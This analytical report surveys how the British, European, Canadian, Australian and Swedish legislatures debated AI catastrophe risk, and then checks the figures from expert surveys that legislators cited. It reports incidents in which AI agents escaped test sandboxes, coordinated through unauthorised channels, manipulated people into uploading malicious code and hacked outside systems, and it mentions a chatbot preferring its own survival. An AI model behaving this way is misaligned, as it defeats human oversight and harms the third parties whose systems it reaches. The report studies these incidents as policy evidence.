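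The precursors make the ban much wider than its title. Work designed to make a model materially better at hacking autonomously would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A British firm that trained an agent to find security holes in hospital networks, so that hospitals could fix them, might face the same maximum sentence as someone trying to build a machine to overthrow the state.

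The draft's test for recklessness presumes a substantial risk whenever a person's work has materially improved one of the skills. Most new frontier models would probably trigger that presumption. The AI Security Institute reported in May that the length of cyber tasks such models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk or had gone ahead when a reasonable person would have stopped.

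A supporter could defend this breadth by arguing that if superintelligence is likely to emerge from ordinary progress in these skills, a law that applied only to unmistakable cases would come too late. But on that reasoning the bill is a proposal to stop most frontier AI development in Britain, and its opponents are entitled to argue against it as one. The bill would also bind the Crown, so government researchers could not build autonomous hacking tools while other states did. Lord Markham had objected to this kind of one-sided restraint in January.

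The enforcement powers are the best part of the draft. Inspectors could enter business premises and bar the company's staff from watching them test a model, which would make it harder to train a model to pass a known test. The home secretary could suspend an activity, or issue an emergency direction lasting up to six months even if nobody had broken the law, which comes close to the kill switch discussed in the spring.

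The draft also addresses a weakness in Sanders's bill, which would give managers a strong reason not to learn what their own models can do. It provides for a scheme to protect people who report accidents, if they had taken the required precautions. But the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, while the home secretary would have six months to set up the scheme. A company that found something alarming after the offences took effect but before the scheme was in place would have little reason to report it.

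Work done wholly abroad would not be an offence, so the ban alone might move research to other countries. The draft would therefore require the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year. The treaty should include inspection and verification that give "a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance". Lord Hunt had said nothing about enforcement when he proposed a moratorium in January. The draft makes it a negotiating aim, though negotiators would still have to work out how to achieve it.

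More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They make up about one in twenty members of the two Houses. More than 100 had backed ControlAI's milder campaign statement by January.

Lord Goldsmith, who had called for a ban in January, asked ministers in September what they were discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield replied that existing regulators dealt with most AI "at the point of use" and that the AI Security Institute shared information with its counterparts abroad (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). His reply did not mention superintelligence or address the case for Sobel's bill, which is about systems that could do harm before anyone uses them. Ministers could have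 made a stronger objection by pointing to the breadth of the bill's offences.

### Ministers respond to the summer's incidents

On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, who now attended Cabinet as minister for AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. She also complained that Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a public body that funds AI research.

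Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave Parliament the government's account of the summer's AI incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported agents that went beyond their operators' intentions. One agent had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Hundreds of others had coordinated for several days through channels they were not meant to have. Some had tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

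Narayan then gave reasons not to read too much into this. Every incident arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and still believed it after they reached the real internet. A sceptic could fairly cite all of these facts, because what an agent does when it thinks it is playing a game is weaker evidence of what it would do if it knew its actions were real. The facts are less reassuring about accidents, because the systems the models reached were real whatever the models believed.

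Narayan also said that existing good practice, together with thorough monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If so, two leading companies and the government's own testing body had all failed to follow good practice, which is an argument for making it compulsory. Later in the statement he said that the affected organisations had met their local cyber security standards, so complying with those standards had not protected them. Both points suggest putting a duty on whoever runs the agents.

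Instead he announced that the government would spend £115 million on biosecurity and on a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and would consider whether to strengthen its security guidance. These defences are useful against criminals as well as runaway agents, but they put no new legal duty on AI developers. Narayan did accept that if AI advanced faster than the means to control it, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security".

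The weakness of relying on goodwill became clear within days. At Prime Minister's Questions, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute, which had no legal right to see it. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

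The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, also reported on AI regulation in September. Coverage that month, such as Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), linked MPs' calls for tighter laws to the whistleblowers then in the news. The committee had already questioned Narayan in February, with Onwurah as a guest, in a session transcribed in its *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Legislators can argue for regulating AI on human rights grounds without relying on any forecast about superintelligence, because a state already has duties to protect people's lives and privacy. But those duties give little guidance on how far to restrict a system that has not yet hurt anyone.

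Narayan's tone shifted several times that autumn. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Five days later, responding to warnings of extinction, he called for countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). On 1 October he complained that Westminster had too much "doomerism" and said he wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*).

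Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction from the technology*, reports that by 2 December he was suggesting that he himself worried about human extinction. The two positions are compatible, since someone can worry about a small chance of extinction and still find his colleagues too gloomy. But in January Lord Leong had answered a whole debate on superintelligence without using the word.

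### "Guardrails for growth"

In July, the committee that Byrne chairs asked to meet the AI Security Institute. It complained in a letter to the institute's director that the request was not confirmed until September (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The committee, by then named the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report is the work of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

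The summary doesn't mention extinction. Its argument for safety rules runs through the economy:

1. Britain gains from AI only if businesses and public services adopt it widely.
2. They will not adopt what they do not trust.
3. Agents that break out of tests and enter government systems have damaged trust.
4. Managing the risks of frontier AI will therefore help the economy grow.

A person who thinks an AI takeover is absurd can still accept every step of the argument, which must help in a committee with members from three parties. Ministers who describe safety and growth as competing goals would also find the argument hard to dismiss. In 2024 a Lords committee had worried that Britain would lose industry and influence by paying too much attention to safety, whereas the MPs now argued that it would lose industry by paying too little.

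The potential economic gain is less certain than the committee's figures suggest. The committee cites estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. From these it derives "up to" £38 billion of extra output annually and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures use the top of the range, while the bottom gives about £12 billion a year. All these figures also measure the total value of AI, but the argument depends on the value of the adoption that mistrust would prevent, for which the summary gives no figure.

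A hospital deciding whether to buy a scan-reading tool may care far more about wrong diagnoses than about agents escaping from a laboratory in California. If so, rules on accuracy would do more for growth than rules on containment. The argument from trust is weakest where a catastrophe would be worst, because it gives no reason to accept a safeguard that reduces growth more than it protects it, so anyone who wants to slow the training of very powerful models has to say what those models might do.

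The committee nevertheless asks for more than its economic case strictly supports. It found ten gaps in the British framework, and the right-hand column below gives an example of each.

| Gap | What it can mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Nobody can say which test result should stop a release |
| Legal powers of access to models | A developer can withhold a model from the AI Security Institute |
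| Independent checks on safety claims | Ministers may have to take a company's word for its own tests |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | The summer's escapes all happened during testing or development |
| Safety evidence before release | A company can publish a model without first showing that it is safe |
| Compulsory incident reports | A company that discovers an escape can keep quiet |
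| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers can ask a company to stop but can't make it |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights |
| Liability and redress | A hacked third party may struggle to get compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An employee who reports a danger may lose their job |

The fourth gap matters most for loss of control, and regulating AI at the point of use can't close it. Closing the sixth would be easier to legislate for, but it would help only when a company knows that an incident has occurred, and Anthropic had overlooked its own incidents for months.

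The committee thinks no single kind of law will be enough and describes five that may be needed together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The criminal penalties address people who want to do damage, so nobody could have been punished under them for the OpenAI escape. A duty to prevent harm would cover that case. It would also mean Parliament doesn't have to predict every danger in advance. But a developer could fairly ask what it has to do to comply, so the first gap, the missing definitions, would need to be filled early.

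The committee cites its own witnesses for its claim that frontier AI is "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". Its account of the danger from hostile users comes from Sir Ken McCallum of MI5, who said in October 2026 that rogue actors were interested in AI for finding targets and for biological weapons. Lord Fairfax and other peers had cited McCallum in January for a different warning, about autonomous systems that evade human control. The committee lists loss of control among the risks that may outpace people's ability to manage them, but it gives more space to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to control afterwards. Its own proposals have the same limit here as the kill switch, because a British licence or liability rule has little effect on a developer in Hangzhou whose model has already been downloaded in Britain.

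### Ben Lake's debate

The day after the report came out, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was to lead a backbench debate in the Commons chamber on the risks of advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the chamber's first debate on regulating such systems, though MPs had already debated AI safety in Westminster Hall in December 2025, where Lake spoke.

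Lake had expected to make his case earlier. On 26 October, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that a debate would take place that evening. It apparently did not, because on 19 November Lake was still calling the upcoming debate the first.

His demands were now more practical than the global prohibition he had asked for in December 2025. He wanted Britain to restrict its development, put binding rules on the most powerful systems, and use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek international cooperation.

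His evidence had also changed. Like members of Congress, he could now cite AI systems "hacking companies and breaching government systems", and Davies reported such breaches in Australia and the United States. For the risk of extinction, he still relied on an expert, a former Anthropic engineer who thought superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within the decade. The breaches make that warning more credible, but they do not show that its timescale is right.

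Lake argued for international cooperation because AI systems are not confined by national borders. This helps explain why Britain needs other countries, but it is also a reason not to expect much from the binding British rules he asked for at the same time. The two demands are consistent if a domestic law gives Britain something to offer in negotiations. Burnham had already called the country "uniquely positioned" to bring others together, but it was unclear whether he would legislate first.

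### The prime minister before the Liaison Committee

Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. The outgoing government had not been pressing ahead with AI legislation either. When peers asked about it on 16 July, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Burnham became prime minister the following week (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026).

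On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs from the select committees question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of their exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne said that some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", and asked how Burnham would protect the country from AI-enabled attacks and from systems advancing too fast to keep safe.

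Byrne had overstated how far the companies had gone. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that AI agents now write code and run experiments, and that in some projects they propose ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and judge the results. But the larger the share of research that AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. The institute is concerned that recursive self-improvement, even if only partial, could happen too fast for people to measure what each model can do and make it safe. It also sees reasons why progress might slow.

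Burnham replied by reading from a letter he had received the day before, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute's directors told him that AI was already speeding up AI development, and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". They were also "highly uncertain" about what would follow, but believed that on the present course AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Narayan had treated this as a hypothetical in September, but the government's own experts now thought it a real possibility.

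The claim is cautious. Burnham went slightly further, saying that fully automated improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The passages he read from the letter do not put a probability on disaster or mention extinction. The letter carries weight because the people who wrote it test the models for the government and have no product to sell, though an institute founded to study these risks has some interest in people taking them seriously.

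Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and some of the rise could come from victims getting better at recognising when attackers had used AI. Even a real increase would be evidence of misuse, not evidence that AI's makers were losing control of it.

He then set out four principles that he wanted to take to the G20:

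1. People keep control at every level, and can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
4. AI should be a force for good, with as much benefit as possible and as little risk.

The second and third match gaps that Byrne's committee had found, and Byrne told him so. Everyone in these debates wants the first, including those who would ban superintelligence because they think it can't be controlled. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) makes it the core of the policy. Applying it to a particular model requires deciding how much evidence of control is enough and what happens to a model that falls short.

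Under the fourth principle, Burnham wanted to concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors". This would reduce misuse, but it would not have prevented the summer's incidents. The agents that escaped were in the hands of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, which are about the best actors his policy could have chosen.

Burnham set out these principles without a bill, a timetable or new legal powers for the institute, and he did not propose to pause or ban anything. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's promise of binding regulation rested on hypothetical abilities when the party made it in 2024, but that models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of security flaws, had since made it urgent. Several of the missing powers, such as a right to see models before their release in Britain, do not have to wait for a treaty.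 This weakens one answer Burnham could give, that a British law would do little without other countries and that he was trying to persuade them first.

Byrne asked whether the leading laboratories would go along with the principles. Burnham said he had been talking to them directly, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry had told him "intervention is needed". A company can sincerely want rules for the whole industry and still keep a model to itself until a law requires otherwise, as Anthropic reportedly did in September.

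## The European Parliament, Canada, Australia and other legislatures, 2023 to 2026

The European Union has had a law on the most powerful AI models since 2024, while neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed one. Members of the European Parliament nevertheless said little about catastrophe when they debated the law. Canadian committees heard several of the scientists who had warned Congress, but the country's main AI bill died before the committees finished. In Australia and Sweden, politicians mostly discussed topics other than catastrophe.

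### Strasbourg in June 2023

The European Parliament debated the AI Act on 13 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement. The European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, had drafted the act in 2021 on the principle that riskier uses of AI need stricter rules. More than 50 people spoke in the debate, most for a minute or two. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023) records each speech in its original language. Speakers mainly disagreed about police use of live facial recognition. About half a dozen mentioned extinction or AI beyond human control.

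Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, was one of the two rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament. He opened by mentioning alarms about "sentient algorithms" wiping out humanity, many of them from technology companies afraid of their own creations. He said Europe had meanwhile been working on risks that already existed, not futuristic ones. The extinction statement does not mention sentience, and Benifei's description made it easier to dismiss, as did a Commons committee's remark about sentient machines that summer.

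Benifei also gave no reason to think extinction unlikely. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price criticises the journal *Nature* for a similar omission in an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A legislature has limited time, so Benifei could reasonably have put present harms first. But Price points out that early decisions about a technology can restrict later ones, which is a reason to consider both kinds of risk while writing the first law.

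Alexandra Geese, a German Green, took the probability seriously. She said that half of all AI researchers had told a 2022 survey there was a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and asked who would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. She added that aviation has safety rules so that people can fly safely, and that the act would do exactly the same for AI. Six weeks later, Lord Fairfax asked the House of Lords almost the same question about boarding an aeroplane, using 5 per cent.

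Price's figures show how much that would require. He estimates that commercial airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. Geese's 10 per cent is a million times higher. If she believed that figure, she needed a far stricter law than the one she was supporting, yet the danger she went on to describe was disinformation.

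Price's standard is hard to use in the other direction too. Nobody could show that a new kind of AI had less than a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone, so a strict regulator would never approve it. Price considers the related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that a tiny chance of enormous harm could be used to forbid almost anything. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. His reply answers someone who wants to ignore the subject, but it depends on the same disputed estimates that Geese used and gives a legislator no way to decide how much safety is enough.

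### Warnings that did not fit the bill

Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative, gave the clearest warning about loss of control. She relied on the March 2023 pause letter and said that nobody, including their creators, could fully control the new "digital minds". "We cannot risk losing control of our civilisation," she concluded, in words close to the letter's own. But she did not ask for a pause. She praised the act's bans on social scoring, some biometric identification and subliminal manipulation, although these would not restrain an AI system that had escaped human control.

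Francesca Donato, an Italian member without a group, cited the same letter and acknowledged the gap more openly. She welcomed the act but said a doubt remained about AI developing out of control, and she hoped other advanced countries would also regulate it strictly.

Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, quoted Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI is an existential threat. He then said that people had invented nuclear weapons and genocide without AI, and argued from this for regulating "the intended use of the technology and not … the technology itself". But Hinton fears what AI might do that nobody intends, so a law that regulated only intended use would miss the danger Andrews had just cited. British ministers faced the same problem when they defended regulation "at the point of use".

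Milan Uhrík, a Slovak member who had worked on AI for his doctorate, said that a student had asked a Microsoft chatbot to choose between its own survival and a person's, and that it had chosen its own. The story shows that a chatbot can produce an alarming answer, but finding out whether it would act on that answer requires an experiment in which it can take actions, such as the later blackmail tests.

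Philippe Olivier, a French nationalist, gave the most extreme forecast of the day. He said specialists expected machines to overtake human intelligence in 2029 and to be a billion times more intelligent than all human brains by 2045. He worried that Europe had fallen behind and would become a digital vassal, but machines that intelligent would raise much larger worries than who owns them. Two years later, members of Congress similarly assumed that whoever built superintelligence would control it.

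Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, compared AI to a tool like a hammer and said that hitting her finger with a hammer was no reason to ban all hammers, though nobody had proposed banning all AI. Her comparison suits a program that waits for instructions, but it applies poorly to agents that carry out long plans on their own.

Supporters of the act rejected a pause as quickly as Senator Blumenthal had. Commissioner Thierry Breton said the law was not a pause, and Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), told colleagues to be realistic because there would be no pauses or moratoriums. Neither explained why a pause was impossible. Sirpa Pietikäinen, a Finnish member of the same party, came closest to calling for prohibition. She said in a written statement that people create AI, that it must stay that way, and that using AI created any other way must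 be a crime. She may have been calling for a ban on AI that designs AI, or only making a strongly worded demand for human oversight.

Members in Strasbourg often brought up China because they feared that Europe would come to resemble it, whereas members of the US House two years later feared that China would build the most powerful AI first. The other rapporteur, Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, described mass surveillance and social scoring as "what China does, not us". Several opponents of facial recognition said much the same, and Zarzalejos complained that they were using China to silence a legitimate debate about security.

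Tudorache ended the debate by calling for "AI alignment", by which he meant agreement between democratic countries about their rules. A keyword search would wrongly count him among those worried about misaligned AI.

The next day members approved Parliament's negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

### Von der Leyen reads out the extinction statement

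The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, gave extinction more prominence than Benifei had. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, delivered in September (von der Leyen, 2023), she read the full extinction statement to Parliament and attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She said AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated" and that the time left to guide it responsibly was shrinking. She then made three proposals.

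The first was to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She called it a "pro-innovation" law and a blueprint for the world, but did not say which of its rules would make extinction less likely. The third was to let start-ups train their models on Europe's public supercomputers. That might help European companies compete, but it is unrelated to preventing extinction, and if it worked very well, there would be more developers who need supervision.

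Von der Leyen's second proposal fitted the warning much better. She wanted a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Experts disagree widely about extinction, so legislators need to know which parts of the evidence are in dispute. The comparison with the IPCC has limits because there is no record of AI catastrophes to match the long temperature records that climate scientists use. She also wanted technology companies to take part, which would mean they helped judge the dangers of their own products. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, now does part of the work she proposed for the panel.

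### How "systemic risk" entered the law

The Commission's 2021 draft contained little about general-purpose models, which can do many different things. Tudorache admitted in June 2023 that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm", and Parliament added duties for the developers of such models. In November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, after talks that the Dutch Green Kim Van Sparrentak said lasted 38 hours. All developers of general-purpose models would have some duties, and those whose models posed a "systemic risk" would have more.

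Members debated the result on 12 March 2024. Benifei, who had set future risks aside nine months earlier, now counted the safety of the most powerful models among the fundamental issues on which Parliament had held firm. He may not have changed his mind about extinction, since a powerful model can also spread disinformation or help hackers. IT-Online quotes him presenting the law as a way to reduce risks, create opportunities, combat discrimination and bring transparency. Breton said the rules managed systemic risks without overburdening developers. Van Sparrentak would have preferred compulsory tests for all large language models and image generators "instead of only the largest ones" (European Parliament, 2024).

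The next day Parliament adopted the act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (European Parliament, official summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). Opposition in the debate was mainly about surveillance. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party, said the act set detailed rules for introducing a surveillance state instead of preventing one.

The law defines systemic risk broadly. It covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The Commission can add other models. Their developers must:

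1. test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce the systemic risks it may cause;
3. report serious incidents;
4. protect the model and its hardware from attack.

Loss of control appears in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the duties but creates none itself. The preamble's list of risks to consider includes biological weapons, models that copy themselves or train other models, and the "unintended issues of control" named in the Bletchley declaration. Hardly anyone had discussed these dangers in the June debate. They entered the law through negotiation and an international text.

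The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the act's timetable the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, explains one way to meet the duties. It requires signatories to examine four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

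These rules are stronger than anything the US or British government can enforce, but they may not cover the incidents of summer 2026. In the March 2024 debate, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, listed an exemption for research and development among his group's successes. The group had good reason to protect researchers from paperwork, and in 2024 a laboratory test still seemed the safest place for a dangerous model. The act does not cover testing a model before its developer puts it on the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, so whether the act's duties applied could depend on whether the company was already selling the model in Europe.

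### Canada: the same scientists, but no law

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The bill contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that would have regulated "high-impact" systems. The Commons industry committee heard from Bengio, who had also testified to the US Senate in July 2023. The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology* lists him alongside two other academics and Elissa Strome, who ran the national strategy for AI research. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. Members never held a final vote on it, so its failure is little evidence of what they thought of the scientists' warnings.

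Three committees then began new inquiries into AI. In September 2025 the Commons ethics committee agreed to study AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated" (House of Commons of Canada, 2025). In October the Senate told its social affairs committee to examine data, privacy, safety, and AI's risks and benefits. The Commons industry committee began its own inquiry in March 2026. The wording of these inquiries doesn't commit anyone to a view on catastrophe, and the committees' choice of witnesses did more to raise the subject.

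On 26 January 2026 the ethics committee spent its first hour hearing a single witness, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). At its next meeting it heard the privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne; David Krueger of the University of Montreal; and Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the American group that published the March 2023 pause letter (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). On 5 February it heard Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI.

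Krueger and Tegmark also spoke on Bernie Sanders's panel in Washington that April. Bengio appeared before the Canadian Senate committee on 12 March. Legislators in both countries therefore heard the case for extinction risk from some of the same people, so matching warnings from Ottawa and Washington may not be independent.

In April 2026 a witness told a Canadian Senate committee that the government should recognise superintelligence as a national and global threat and ban its development. The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) gives two reasons, the erosion of democracy and human extinction. The wording resembles ControlAI's British campaign statement, though two groups with the same aim could easily have chosen it independently.

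The two reasons complement each other because they make opposite assumptions about whether people could control superintelligence. It could destroy a democracy if it obeyed a small group that wanted power, whereas the usual argument for extinction is that it would obey nobody. A sceptic who thinks engineers will solve the control problem has answered only the extinction argument. The sceptic could still reply that ordinary laws against abuse of power are enough to protect democracy, or that foreign developers could still create both dangers if Canada banned superintelligence.

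The industry committee also heard about other subjects, of which Giuliani (2026), writing for Mines Action Canada, highlights military AI, autonomous weapons and public trust. Mines Action Canada campaigns on weapons, so its selection may not be representative. Autonomous weapons may be easier for a committee to handle than superintelligence, because they could cause mass death without being especially intelligent and legislators can start from existing treaties and military law.

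The industry committee finished its hearings on 16 June and expected to report in the autumn. The Senate of Canada gave its social affairs committee until 31 December 2026 to report. By the summer of 2026, Canada had spent four years on C-27 and its successors without passing a general law on AI.

### Australia and Sweden

In November 2024 the Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence published 13 recommendations. It asked for an economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI, with general-purpose models included in the list of such uses. Most of its other recommendations concerned workers, copyright, automated government decisions and the demands of data centres. None was aimed specifically at extinction or loss of control.

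A general-purpose model is not really a "use", but including it could have brought frontier AI under compulsory safety rules without requiring senators to agree about a takeover. The British committee that reported in November 2026 similarly avoided the need for such agreement by defending safety rules as good for growth. The Australian government chose a different course in its national AI plan of December 2025, relying mainly on existing laws, together with a new AI safety institute. This left Australia close to the British position, with public experts to study frontier models but no special law to govern them.

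In Sweden, mostly academics discussed the subject, at least until late 2023. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that focused on it. Three researchers divided up these articles and judged whether each one's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk.

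Of the 74 articles, 11 were about long-term risk, 31 were about short-term risk and 32 were not about risk. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the 11 on long-term risk, and one mathematician seems to have written four of them. No computer scientist wrote any of the 11. Politicians wrote 14 articles, none on long-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics were leading the debate and that politicians mostly avoided the subject of risk.

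The study is small, and its categories are rough. "Long-term" covered any hypothetical scenario as well as threats to humanity's existence, so the number of articles about extinction may be even lower than 11. Nobody coded the same article twice as a check, and the breakdown by type of risk includes only 12 of the politicians' 14 articles. However, the count of zero for long-term risk matches the text, and the finding is plausible.

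Newspaper articles are an imperfect guide to what happens in a parliament. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as "relatively silent" on AI but did not study its debates. They suggest that the EU had taken over the important decisions, which would give national politicians less reason to speak. Arba Kokalari and Sara Skyttedal, the two members who spoke in Swedish during the June 2023 debate in Strasbourg, had one of those decisions before them. Both used their time to argue that police should be able to use AI against terrorists and kidnappers.

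### The countries compared

| Legislature | Threats named | Sources cited or heard | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Loss of control, biological weapons and a Chinese victory; escaped agents from summer 2026 | Company heads, scientists, tests and incidents | Licences, testing, kill switches and, in one bill, a ban; many members wanted speed |
| British Parliament | Superintelligence and extinction in the Lords; harm to trust and growth in the 2026 Commons report | Executives, Hinton, MI5 and campaign briefings | A moratorium or ban from some backbenchers; research and existing regulators from ministers |
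| European Parliament | Mainly surveillance, discrimination and disinformation; extinction occasionally | The March 2023 letter, a 2022 survey and Hinton | The AI Act, with extra duties for the most powerful models |
| Canadian Parliament | Superintelligence, privacy and autonomous weapons, all raised in evidence | Bengio, Krueger, Tegmark and other invited witnesses | Regulation; a ban on superintelligence from one witness |
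| Australian Senate committee | High-risk uses, and harm to workers and creators | Public evidence and a government paper on guardrails | A law on high-risk uses that includes general-purpose models |

Legislators on three continents make the same arguments, partly because they rely on the same few letters, surveys and scientists. Josh Hawley in Washington, Lord Goldsmith in London and Elżbieta Kruk in Strasbourg drew different conclusions from the March 2023 pause letter. Hawley was open to a pause, Goldsmith wanted a ban, and Kruk supported a law that contained neither.

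The work before each chamber probably explains some of the difference. The European Parliament had to settle a long bill and some 3,300 amendments, so members argued over clauses, and the clause that divided them most was about cameras. The peers who debated superintelligence in January 2026 had no bill to settle, so they could use their four-minute speeches to discuss catastrophe without having to agree on a definition of it.

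## Factual claims in the debates, checked against their sources

Legislators in different countries draw on the same few surveys, tests and quotations, so they often make the same mistakes. The claims checked here, some alarming and some reassuring, come mostly from the British debates of December 2025 and January 2026, where speakers gave enough detail to trace many of their sources. Most of the claims contain something true that the speaker exaggerated or that had gone out of date. The speakers' arguments usually hold up better than the facts they cited.

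### How many researchers fear extinction

According to Hansard, Lord Strasburger told the Lords on 29 January 2026 that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers "a majority assigned at least a 10% chance" to superintelligence causing something as bad as extinction.

He was almost certainly citing AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts emailed about 4,270 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. For the main question, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent between five long-run outcomes for humanity. Of those who answered, 48 per cent gave at least 10 per cent to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 5 per cent, and a quarter gave zero.

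So the share was just under half. Strasburger may have been thinking of a different question, which asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, so at least half of the respondents gave 10 per cent or more, but only 162 people answered. Other researchers gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. A disaster caused by loss of control can't be more likely than one caused by AI in general, so at least one of these medians is misleading. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be due to chance, or to people finding a specific story more convincing than a general one.

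Newer figures were available when Strasburger spoke. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey from October 2023 with 2,778 replies. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance had fallen to 38 per cent. On three questions directly about extinction or disempowerment, that share ranged from 41 to 51 per cent.

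Only 15 per cent of the people invited in 2023 took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives two good reasons to doubt this. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. But the second reason also means that many of the experts legislators cite were making a first guess.

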